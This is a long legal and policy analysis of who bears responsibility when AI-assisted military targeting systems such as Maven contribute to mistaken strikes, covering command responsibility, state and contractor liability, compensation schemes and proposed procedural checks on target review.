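The modern doctrine of command responsibility began with the case of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines in 1944 and 1945. His troops killed many thousands of civilians, especially in Manila. Yamashita's lawyers argued that he had neither ordered nor known of the killings, and that American attacks had disrupted his communications. A US military commission convicted him, stressing that the crimes were widespread and that he had made no effective attempt to discover and control them. In February 1946 the US Supreme Court upheld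 the commission's authority and held that commanders must take appropriate measures within their power to control their troops, and the army hanged Yamashita later that month. In dissent, Justice Frank Murphy objected that nobody had alleged that Yamashita knew of the crimes.

Lawyers still disagree about whether the commission inferred that Yamashita must have known or punished him without proof of knowledge. Later law requires more. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, prosecutors must prove all of the following about a military commander:

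- Forces under the commander's effective control committed crimes.
- The commander knew of the crimes or, in the circumstances, should have known.
- The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them, or to report them for investigation.
- The crimes resulted from the commander's failure to control those forces properly.

"Should have known" is a negligence standard. The standard in customary law, in the Red Cross wording that West quotes, is "had reason to know", which many lawyers think requires that some warning reached the commander. For civilian superiors, such as a defense secretary or a company executive, Article 28 requires that they knew about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

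The case of Jean-Pierre Bemba shows how hard the third element can be to prove. Bemba, a Congolese politician, sent his militia into the neighboring Central African Republic in 2002, where its fighters murdered, raped and looted. In 2016 the ICC sentenced him to 18 years in prison in its first conviction for command responsibility. The appeals judges acquitted him in 2018 by three votes to two. The majority held that the trial judges had not properly considered the difficulties of commanding troops in another country. They wrote that a commander doesn't have to take every conceivable measure, and that judges shouldn't use hindsight to list things he might have done. They also found that part of the conviction went beyond the facts in the charges.

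A theater commander in an AI-assisted war could use the same defense, pointing to training, written rules and a legal office that reviewed targets. Prosecutors would have a better case if they could identify a specific measure that was feasible at the time, such as an order to recheck every target that had an alert about old intelligence. But they would first have to prove that somebody under the commander had committed a crime.

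### Whether a machine's error can be a subordinate's crime

Commanders can be liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but most lawyers think this doctrine, called command responsibility, can't treat a machine as a subordinate. A crime requires a guilty state of mind, which software doesn't have, and a commander can't punish a program. Heller names only two scholars who disagree, Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias. In his account, command responsibility still applies to the people who use a machine. If an analyst deliberately feeds civilians' names into a targeting system, for example, the analyst's commander can be liable in the usual way. But if everyone involved makes an honest mistake, nobody has committed a crime that a commander could have prevented or punished.

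Scharf and Bazzy want courts to treat decision-support systems as "digital subordinates". A commander would have to ensure that a system was properly trained and tested, monitor its performance, step in when it went wrong and seek out information about its faults. Discipline would apply to the people behind the system. Scharf and Bazzy would also treat developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders of a sort, since each controls part of what the system does.

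This approach easily covers the colonel, who knew the error rate, had the power to order a check and didn't. It describes fairly well what a careful commander should do, but it is much less convincing as a reading of existing law. The doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, and calling the system a subordinate doesn't meet that requirement. If courts ignored it, they would in effect create a new offense of negligently supervising software. A legislature could reasonably do that, but judges would have a harder time justifying the offense to a defendant who had no warning that it existed. Developers fit the doctrine especially badly, because they usually can't stop a strike or punish the person who ordered it.

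Scharf and Bazzy also propose treating people as accessories to a "digital co-perpetrator". They rely on the ICC's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, as an accessory. He had knowingly contributed to a group's crimes by helping supply weapons for an attack on the village of Bogoro. They compare him to officers and engineers who knowingly contribute to a system likely to cause unlawful harm. But the fighters at Bogoro meant to kill civilians, and Katanga knew it. The colonel's staff and software have no such common criminal purpose.

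There are good reasons to reject strict liability, under which prosecutors would not have to prove fault. It would conflict with the Rome Statute, which states would have to agree to amend. It would also punish a colonel who had checked every target carefully in the same way as one who had checked none.

It may be easier to hold the colonel responsible through a human analyst. Suppose an analyst under the colonel knows that names are often wrong and passes them on without checking them. If recklessness is enough for a war crime, the analyst may have committed one, and the colonel may be liable for failing to prevent it. If the crime requires intent, the analyst is probably not guilty, and the command responsibility case against the colonel fails too.

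### The dispute over an accountability gap

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) made the best-known case that autonomous weapons would leave nobody answerable. Its author summed up the finding in Budapest Business Journal's *Killer Robots and the Laws of Man*, saying that the programmer, manufacturer, commander and operator would, in most cases, "all escape liability". Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) warned that such a weapon might sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (Justice in Conflict, 2025) adds that unpredictable machine behavior makes it hard to prove intent, knowledge or recklessness, even when a commander or programmer helped cause the harm.

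These arguments concern weapons that choose their own targets. With decision-support software, a person approves each strike, so investigators at least have somebody to question. In the colonel's case, the error was also foreseeable, because the colonel knew the rate. The legal requirement of intent, which existed long before the software, may still prevent a conviction.

Heller makes much the same point about autonomous weapons. He accepts that nobody will be criminally responsible for some of their errors, but notes that the same is true when a soldier makes an honest mistake or the wind carries a bomb into a nearby village. A gap in responsibility is a reason to reject the weapons only if it is larger than the existing one. On this view, the colonel should be treated like an officer who relies on an informant known to be wrong one time in ten. If a court would acquit that officer, acquitting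 the colonel would not show a problem specific to AI.

This argument is persuasive for a single strike, but less so for a campaign. Suppose analysts working by hand find 50 targets and get 20 percent wrong, or 10. A system then finds 1,000 targets and gets 10 percent wrong, or 100. The error rate has halved, but ten times as many people may die in strikes for which nobody is guilty. Heller says critics must show that machines would make such errors "more often" than soldiers do. In this example, the system makes them less often if one counts mistakes per strike, but more often if one counts them over the whole war.

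Bo, a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute in The Hague, rejects the comparison between human and machine errors. She argues that armed forces mostly use people and machines together, and that each influences the other's errors. There are also few reliable statistics on human targeting errors to compare with a machine's. She agrees that an accountability gap already exists but doesn't think lawyers should accept it as inevitable. Because people increasingly supervise machines, she expects criminal law to pay more attention to failures to act and to whether someone could foresee and understand the risk of harm.

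The colonel would be a strong candidate for prosecution under such a standard. Bo warns against blaming operators who had little control, so she would probably also want investigators to look at whoever accepted a 10 percent error rate and set a pace that left seconds for each review. But her argument is partly a forecast. By her account, nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime involving an AI-enabled targeting system, so no court had adopted the standard she expects.

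In his reply, *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) accepts that Lavender and Gospel raise serious concerns and that it is reasonable to fear automation bias. But he points out that the bias does harm only when the system's advice is wrong, and that people also reject good advice. He is right that whether these systems help or hinder human judgment is an empirical question, but fewer errors overall wouldn't settle who should be held responsible for the shopkeeper's death.

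West is the most optimistic, arguing that command and state responsibility are already sufficient. She would ask whether the commander understood the system, used it lawfully and as intended, and responded properly when something went wrong. The colonel would probably fail this test, but a lack of care doesn't prove intent, so West's optimism is easier to defend for states than for individual officers.

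### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

Many people contribute to an AI-assisted strike, and each can say that somebody else was responsible. The developer trained the model, a testing office passed it, a general set the pace of operations, an analyst accepted the target, a lawyer found no objection and a colonel approved the strike. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, in which a group can cause serious harm although no single member seems to have done enough to deserve the blame.

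Heller thinks critics exaggerate the problem of assigning responsibility, because only one of the people involved needs a guilty state of mind. He imagines a weapon that mistakes police uniforms for military ones. The programmer who tested it knew about the error, but the officer who activated it did not. Heller says a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. That may be optimistic, because aiding and abetting normally requires someone else to commit a crime, and the officer committed none. Prosecutors might instead argue that the programmer used the officer as an innocent agent, a doctrine that IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* discusses. They would usually have to prove that the programmer wanted the police dead or was practically certain they would die.

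Command responsibility is somewhat easier to apply when many people are involved. In the case of Naser Orić, a Bosnian commander, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that prosecutors don't have to name the subordinates who committed a crime if they can show the culprits belonged to a unit under the commander's control.

In practice, when many people contribute to a strike, one of them often takes most of the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system.

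One of her examples is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The control room had no direct display of how much cooling water was left, and the readings operators relied on suggested there was too much, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Part of the core melted. Managers had known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe but kept the reactor running. Newspapers still blamed the accident mainly on human error by the operators.

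The same thing happened after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but they charged the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone and pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was at fault, but Uber had designed the test and decided that one person should watch the road for hours while the car drove.

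In the earlier log of the fuel depot strike, Analyst 17, who deleted the date, is the obvious person to blame. The log would probably not mention a general demanding more targets in a meeting. Detailed records of clicks could therefore worsen a moral crumple zone unless armed forces also record who approved the software, the staffing and the pace. The Pentagon official who said the human operator was responsible for lawful use was describing the arrangement Elish warns about.

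Operators are sometimes at fault. Analyst 17 removed a warning that two other people needed, and a reprimand might be fair. But it would do little to prevent another strike if the next analyst also had only four minutes.

### What a state owes

A state can be responsible even if investigators never identify who made the mistake. West explains that the conduct of the armed forces counts as the state's own, even when troops exceed their orders. If that conduct breaks international law, the state must stop it and make full reparation for the harm. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022) argues that the state remains responsible for an autonomous weapon's effects because a commander authorizes its use. The link between the state and those effects is even more direct when an officer approves each target.

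West distinguishes hardware malfunctions from unforeseeable software errors. Neither makes an individual guilty if no human was at fault. But she argues that if states want the benefits of systems based on probabilities, they must accept responsibility when those systems cause unlawful attacks. The shopkeeper's family could then have a strong legal argument against the state even if a court acquitted the colonel.

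The state may still argue that no breach occurred. Crootof points out that a state is responsible only for internationally wrongful acts, and an honest and reasonable mistake may not qualify as one. This defense would be weak for the colonel's strike, because a one-in-ten error rate was a reason to look more closely. It would be stronger if analysts had spent a week on the target and a well-placed source had deceived them.

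Enforcement is a bigger obstacle. Governments usually bring claims under international law against other governments, and the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. Iran sued the United States there after the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of 248 Iranian victims, about $249,000 per victim, without admitting legal liability. Iran would have more trouble suing over Minab because the United States has since ended the 1955 friendship treaty under which Iran had brought several cases.

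### Lawsuits against contractors

Companies that supply American forces have strong protection in US courts. In *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 case about a Marine pilot who drowned in a helicopter, the Supreme Court blocked many claims over defective designs. The protection applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them and the supplier disclosed dangers it knew about and the government didn't.

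The closest precedent for targeting software is *Koohi v. United States* (1992), which arose from the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an airliner. Relatives of people killed on the airliner sued the US government and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis system. A federal appeals court dismissed the claims, reasoning that people harmed in combat could not bring such suits against either the government or the companies.

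In April 2026 the US Supreme Court narrowed military contractors' protection from lawsuits. Winston Tyler Hencely, a former soldier, had sued the contractor Fluor over a 2016 suicide bombing at a US base in Afghanistan, carried out by a man who worked for Fluor. The Army had found that Fluor failed in its duties to the government, according to Bean Kinney's *A Bombshell for Preemption Precedent*. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the Court held that federal law didn't block Hencely's claims, because the government had neither ordered nor authorized the conduct he was suing over. The vote was six to three, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Supreme Court Further Exposes Military Contractors to State Tort Liability*.

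This could matter for a company such as Palantir. If a contract required software to flag every target with old intelligence and a programming mistake disabled the flags, a claim over that mistake would resemble Hencely's, because the company would have departed from its instructions. The company would have a much stronger defense if officers had seen the flags and ignored them, or if the Pentagon had approved software without any. The law firm Bean Kinney expects the ruling to affect service contracts more than product contracts. Targeting platforms often involve both, since companies also update the software and help forces use it.

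Crootof wrote the day after the ruling that contractors are "indemnified from product liability". That is now too broad, but it is still nearly true for victims abroad. Hencely was an American soldier suing over security on a base. An Iranian family would have to get past the rules on secrecy and judicial review of military decisions, and then prove that the software caused the strike. Rethinking SLIC, a website on international criminal law, adds that negligence claims may fail because developers can't foresee everything a learning system will do. A company that knew its system was wrong one time in ten would find it harder to make that argument.

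### Compensation without proof of a crime

Crootof would make compensation independent of anyone's guilt. Her later article, also called *War Torts*, proposes requiring states to pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts in armed conflict. Criminal courts would still try people for war crimes, just as a drunk driver may face both a prosecution and a claim for damages.

The shopkeeper's family would no longer have to prove what the colonel was thinking or how the model reached its score, which would greatly simplify most AI cases. They would still need evidence that the strike killed the shopkeeper and that he was a civilian, and a government could still insist that he was a fighter.

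Hathaway and Squires (2026) explain in *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* that states currently owe compensation only for unlawful harm, and that victims often don't receive it even then. The United States sometimes makes voluntary condolence payments, but it made none for the three Yemen strikes. Governments have also set up special claims bodies after particular wars. Crootof (2023) argues in *Implementing War Torts* that these bodies tend to help politically popular groups and leave out everyone else.

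*Avoid or Compensate* considers a similar rule for incidental harm to civilians and acknowledges concerns about deterrence and enforcement. Enforcement would be difficult because the states that carry out the most strikes have the least reason to sign up. A state that had to pay for every civilian death might also investigate less or classify more of the dead as fighters. An enemy that hides among civilians could leave an attacker who had followed every rule owing compensation, unless the system allowed a defense or split the cost between both sides.

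A rich state could also come to treat payments as an acceptable price for killing. At the *Vincennes* rate, unadjusted for inflation, the 153 civilian deaths the Pentagon counted for 2025 would cost about $38 million. The full civilian harm program cost about $80 million a year, so it would have to prevent about 320 deaths a year to pay for itself in avoided compensation. Compensation at that rate would matter a great deal to the families but give the Pentagon only a modest reason to check its targets more carefully.

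## Proposals for assigning the checks

Other proposals aim to prevent mistaken strikes by changing the checks themselves. Several would be easy to adopt, and armed forces or other professions already use versions of them. Deciding who must act when a check reveals a problem is usually harder.

### An expiry date on target data

An old database entry can look as valid on a screen as a new one. An expiry rule would stop the software from sending a target for approval once the evidence about its use passed an age limit. Intelligence staff would set the limit for each type of target. A runway's use rarely changes, so its limit might be a year, but the limit for a building in a town might be 30 days.

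The age of a place's entry should be counted from the latest new evidence about what the place is used for. Analysts reviewed the Minab building several times without correcting its entry, so counting from the latest review would have made the entry appear current.

Suppose a command has 10,000 targets on its list and each refresh takes half an hour. Refreshing every target every 90 days would take about 20,000 hours a year, or 11 full-time analysts. Refreshing 2,000 buildings in towns every 30 days and the other 8,000 targets once a year would take nine analysts and put most of the work where civilians live.

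Armed forces already have weaker versions of this rule. A brochure for Palantir's *Target Workbench*, an application for building targets, advertises alerts about "the decay time of intelligence". Central Command has tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets since Minab, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. But CNN's sources said commanders had gone ahead despite alerts about old data on Iranian targets. A commander who wants to strike an expired target should have to sign a written override. This would still allow strikes in emergencies, and investigators would know who made the decision.

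It would be wise to introduce the rule in peacetime, because the first weeks would be difficult. The Decoder reports that target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old, and much of a list like that might expire on the day the rule took effect.

### A second source with a separate origin

Three documents in a folder may all repeat one intercepted call. The analyst who builds the folder could record the first report behind each document and count all documents that trace back to the same report as one source. A second analyst would then look for evidence with a different origin, such as a new satellite image or an aid group's list of its sites. This addresses common-cause failure, in which one bad source makes several documents wrong, and which another reader of the same folder can't fix.

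US intelligence agencies learned a similar lesson from Iraq. The false claim that Iraq had mobile weapons laboratories rested largely on one informant, code-named Curveball. Since 2007 the agencies have required analysts to describe their sources in finished reports, though a description doesn't guarantee that two sources are independent.

If the second analyst spent 20 minutes on each target, checking the Iran war's average of 340 targets a day would require about ten analysts on 12-hour shifts. Software could do part of the work. Some targeting experts hope to compare target databases automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. A person would need to review mismatches because an enemy could label a missile base as a school on a public map.

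### A limit on targets per reviewer

Defense One argues that the Minab strike showed that Maven moved targets through the process faster than people could validate each step. In a June 2026 briefing, Human Rights Watch asked states to keep the speed and scale of military AI within "the cognitive capacities of users", but neither organization proposes a numerical limit.

In the United States, federal rules let a laboratory worker examine at most 100 cervical smear slides by hand in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours of work, which allows an average of 4.8 minutes per slide. Supervisors must also recheck at least 10 percent of the cases judged normal. Congress required limits in 1988, after newspapers reported that overworked screeners were missing cancers.

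A similar rule for deliberate targets might allow each reviewer 40 in a 12-hour shift, with 15 minutes for each target and two hours of breaks. A force would need nine reviewers for 340 targets a day and 25 for 1,000. The component commander who assigns the staff would be responsible for the limit and have to add people or drop the least important targets when the queue grew too long. Strikes to protect troops under fire would be exempt.

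No armed force has published such a limit. Few people are required, but they need training. Jack Shanahan, former head of Project Maven, has said that as early as 2017 he could barely find anyone for targeting jobs. Reviewers could also leave a folder open for 15 minutes without reading it. Rechecking a tenth of approved targets, as the laboratories do with normal slides, would help expose this.

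### Software that searches for civilians

Palantir was demonstrating tools for this purpose in June 2025, eight months before the Minab strike. *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes Palantir's Collateral Concern Check, which makes operators search the area around a proposed target for places such as schools, hospitals and housing. The search always includes the no-strike list. The command chooses any other data, the radius and how many times to run the check. Target Workbench can also use AI to look for signs of civilians in sources such as photographs, videos and aid workers' reports, and a user confirms or rejects each finding.

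Nobody has published whether Central Command ran these checks on the naval base in Minab. Palantir, the command and the Pentagon's Maven office afterwards made dozens of changes to Maven, including Palantir's new function for rechecking intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World. Maven can now also help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian, and the command has added more public information on civilian activity.

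Maven can't correct the authoritative databases, however. An analyst might resolve a warning inside Maven while the Defense Intelligence Agency's entry stays wrong, and another command could later import that entry. Something similar happened to the 2019 note about the school. During a war, a named official at the agency should have to answer each proposed correction within a day, and Maven should block the target until the official answers.

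Whether people use the warnings will depend largely on how many are false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 targets are wrong, and the software flags 14 of them along with 10 percent of the correct ones. It produces 112 warnings, and one in eight is justified. Five analysts could divide these among themselves and spend half an hour on each in a single shift. If the software flags half of the correct targets instead, there are 504 warnings and only one in 36 is justified. Busy commanders would probably start to ignore them.

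A command that wants to strike quickly has a reason to choose a smaller search radius, but a 50-meter search won't find a clinic 60 meters away. Civilian harm specialists would be better placed to choose the radius and the data, provided the Pentagon rebuilds their units.

There is little evidence yet that such software protects people. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early experiments with Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. Those experiments came well before the present tools, so they are weak evidence about the new functions. The Pentagon could provide better evidence by publishing how many planted errors the functions catch.

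### A pause after grave civilian harm

Hudson wants Congress to create a "civilian stop rule" for AI-assisted targeting. Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would lead to a temporary suspension of the system in comparable missions, an independent review of the data and approvals, and a public explanation of the system's role. He borrows the idea from the "error budget" in software engineering. When a service fails more often than its engineers have agreed to tolerate, they stop releasing new versions until they understand the problem. The Red Cross has also recommended retesting or suspending systems when doubts arise about their reliability, safety or lawful use.

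The US military already pauses the use of equipment that kills its own people. In December 2023 it grounded its Osprey aircraft for three months after a crash off Japan killed eight airmen. There is no public record of a comparable pause in the use of targeting software. The changes to Maven after the Minab strike may have been useful, but the strikes continued.

Congress could let the Pentagon's testing director order the pause, with a right of appeal to the defense secretary, because a theater commander in the middle of a campaign has strong reasons to wait for more evidence. The rule should require only that the system had handled the target, not proof that AI caused the harm. Nobody could have supplied that proof after the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.

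A military can pause one category of strikes without stopping the war. After Minab, for instance, Central Command could have paused strikes on buildings it knew mainly from old database entries while continuing to attack missile launchers it could see. If 3,000 such buildings remained on the list and each took half an hour to recheck, 25 analysts would have needed five days.

A pause under Hudson's rule might increase civilian deaths if tired analysts replaced software that made fewer mistakes. The rule would be safer if staff could keep using the functions that search for civilians during it. An enemy might also invent casualties, or put civilians in danger, to trigger a pause. The director could require evidence from more than one side and let the pause expire after a week unless reviewers found a fault.

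### Protection for people who object

An analyst may doubt a target and say nothing, because superiors want more targets or because colleagues who objected have lost their jobs. Since 1988, US law has banned reprisals against service members who report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general. The law helps after a strike, but an inspector general can't respond to a report in the 20 minutes before one.

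A force could let any reviewer send a target back once, with a written reason and without asking permission. The commander could overrule the reviewer, also in writing. If reviewers sent back 5 percent of 340 targets a day and each took another half hour, this would add less than nine hours of work. Commanders could move a reviewer who blocked targets without good reason to another job, but somebody outside the unit should approve the move.

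Confidential reports would also help a force find recurring faults, and aviation offers a model. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes to NASA instead of to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish them. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports them within ten days. NASA removes names from the reports and publishes warnings.

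Reports about targets would have to stay on a classified network, and few people could read them. Staff also have to trust whoever receives their reports. Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, so an analyst may doubt that the office can protect anyone, despite the protections in the statute.

### One owner for each question

When several people sign a folder, each can assume that another has checked the building. The remedy is to assign each important question to one named person, who must record the evidence for the answer. This table assigns the questions for the compound that a folder lists as a fuel depot. The times are estimates.

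| Question | Owner | Evidence to record | Minutes | If there is no good answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the compound used for today? | An analyst who did not build the folder | A recent image and a source with a separate origin | 30 | No approval |
| Which sources share an origin? | The analyst who built the folder | The first report behind each document | 10 | Count them as one |
| Who lives, works or shelters there? | Civilian harm specialist | Aid groups' lists, no-strike search, local reports | 20 | Assume the highest plausible number |
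| How often is the model wrong here? | Liaison from the software's program office | Test results for this version and terrain | 5 | Treat its label only as a lead |
| How much harm would each weapon cause? | Targeting officer | Collateral damage estimate, using the specialist's count | 20 | Refer to a higher commander |
| Would the strike be lawful? | Legal adviser | Date of the evidence, and written reasons | 15 | Advise delay |
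| Is it worth striking now? | Approving commander | Expected advantage, and a reply to any objection | 10 | Wait |
| Has anything changed? | Watch officer with live video | Time of the last look | Until impact | Call off the strike |
| Who was there? | Assessors from outside the command | Site, witnesses and software log | Days or weeks | Keep the case open |

In this example, the analyst and the civilian harm specialist would each have a good chance of finding the aid group, because they would look outside the folder.

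Before the strike, the first seven owners would spend a total of 110 minutes on each target. The first four can work at the same time, so a target could be ready in 75 minutes. A force would need about 52 people on 12-hour shifts to check 340 targets a day, and about 153 to check 1,000. That is several times the team of 20 in CSET's account of Maven, but far fewer than the 2,000 people who did similar work in 2003. Staff could answer most of the questions about deliberate targets weeks in advance.

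The table doesn't suit a launcher that is about to fire. For that target, the watch officer would have to answer the first question from live video, and staff would need to map civilians and test the model before the operation began.

Assigning each check to a named person can become a formality. After eight hospitals adopted a World Health Organization safety checklist, deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent of surgical patients. When hospitals across Ontario later had to use surgical checklists, the death rate hardly changed, possibly because some staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Requiring the person responsible for each check to attach evidence makes this harder, though not impossible.

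The same page should also name the officers who set the software's threshold and the deadline and decided how many reviewers to assign, so that the analyst is not blamed for failures they had little control over.

### Lost speed, missed targets and secrecy

David Deptula, a retired lieutenant general who led air operations early in the Afghanistan war, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that restrictive rules once led the United States to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. He asked how many people had died as a result. In 2015, planners fighting the Islamic State in Syria told him that approval for a target could take more than 45 days.

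These drawbacks are real, but Deptula attributes them to rules about who could approve a strike and how much civilian harm was acceptable. In Afghanistan, a four-star general at first had to approve every bomb, and some targets in Syria required complete certainty that no civilian would be hurt. Having an analyst spend 30 minutes on a building adds neither requirement. Better information about the building might even let a junior officer approve a strike sooner.

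Waiting can also do little harm. Houston Cantwell, now a retired brigadier general, was escorting an Army convoy in Afghanistan in 2010 when it came under fire from buildings in a town. He and his wingman held their bombs because they feared for the people nearby, and a gunship destroyed the firing positions 15 minutes later. Cantwell could judge that the enemy fire was doing little damage, but a crew whose comrades were dying could not have waited.

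Deptula doubts that these tools would be much use in a war with China, where he expects thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day, many of them far from civilians. At 10,000 targets a day, the checks in the table would require more than 1,500 people. A force could reserve them for targets in places where civilians could plausibly be. If a tenth of the targets were in such places, 153 people could do the work. A defense official told the magazine that speed would put civilians at much higher risk in such a war, and that jamming could send weapons astray, which no check on a target folder would prevent.

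Forces also partly choose how fast they operate. Human Rights Watch argues that a force can't use time pressure it created to excuse failing to take precautions.

Secrecy is a weaker objection to most of these proposals because they work inside the armed forces. An expiry date or a limit on reviewers reveals nothing to an enemy unless the force publishes the exact figures. Questions to aid groups can cover a whole district, so they don't have to reveal a target. Marijan accepts protection for sensitive operations but wants governments to be clearer about how they test and monitor these systems.

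### What states have agreed

The international agreements are much more general than these proposals. The table compares their scope and legal force.

| Agreement | Does it cover decision-support systems? | Does it bind states? |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Yes; its definition of AI includes software that generates recommendations | No |
| REAIM summit documents, 2023, 2024 and 2026 | Yes, as part of military AI in general | No |
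| UN General Assembly resolutions 79/239 and 80/58 | Yes, as part of military AI in general | No |
| Geneva decision, November 2026 | Probably not; it concerns autonomous weapons | Not yet; states have left the question open |

The United States developed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and 54 states had endorsed it by September 2024. West explains that a working group led by Canada and Portugal took on three of its accountability measures. Under these measures, states should ensure that personnel use appropriate care, that the relevant defense staff can audit a system's methods and data sources, and that people who approve the system's use understand its limits and the risk of automation bias. The measures would support several of the proposals, especially the one to give reviewers test results, but a state could endorse all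 three and still give an analyst only 20 seconds per target.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in 2023. About 60 countries backed the blueprint from the second summit, in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, and the United States and China did not. Human Rights Watch credits such initiatives with raising awareness but thinks their abstract language of "responsibility" may obscure duties that states already have.

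In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, its first on military AI in general, by 159 votes to 2. The resolution affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked for states' views. Resolution 80/58 led to informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. Neither resolution sets a standard for a particular strike.

The decision of 21 November 2026 could eventually have more force. After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, which will probably not cover Maven. West uses a US and Canadian definition under which an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets that the operator did not identify before activating it. Under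 that definition, an officer who approves a target from Maven has identified it, even if the officer knows very little about it.

Human Rights Watch asked states in June for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions" until they ensure reliable data, traceable systems and informed human decisions. It also wants prompt disclosure of how armed forces use AI, common practices for testing and post-strike review, and accessible remedies for victims. Separately, it wants a treaty on autonomous weapons.

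A moratorium would prevent errors from systems like Lavender more reliably than any rule about reviewers. It would also give up whatever accuracy good systems add, and states at war are very unlikely to accept it. Its wording may allow a compromise in which a force stops using AI to nominate targets but keeps using it to check proposed targets for schools, since software that only raises doubts about a target arguably isn't the basis for striking it.

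### National rules and their limits

Some governments would rather write their own rules. Before the Geneva decision, the United States proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. The Political Declaration reflects a similar preference. West describes it as a move away from arguments over a ban or new law and towards shared practice. Russia has also resisted binding rules, long arguing that existing law is sufficient and that each state should decide how to keep people in control of its weapons.

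A practical argument for this view is that a treaty is unlikely to specify how old a satellite image may be or how many folders one analyst may review, and it would be hard to amend each time the software changed. Governments also can't easily inspect an opponent's targeting system. Marijan, who supports stronger international governance, points out that states could give reviewers enough training, time and authority without waiting for negotiations.

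National rules are easier to abandon than a treaty, though. The Pentagon spent years building its civilian harm program, then dismantled most of it within months, although federal law required parts of it. A treaty would give other governments a reason to object if a state dropped its checks, but it would need to cover decision-support systems, and the states that use them most would have to join.

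The pressure to speed up targeting extends beyond the United States and Israel. Human Rights Watch reports that British forces tested a prototype called Project ASGARD in Estonia in 2025, and that its backers presented it as a way to cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. Britain could limit each reviewer's workload before the system enters service, while doing so would only slow an exercise.
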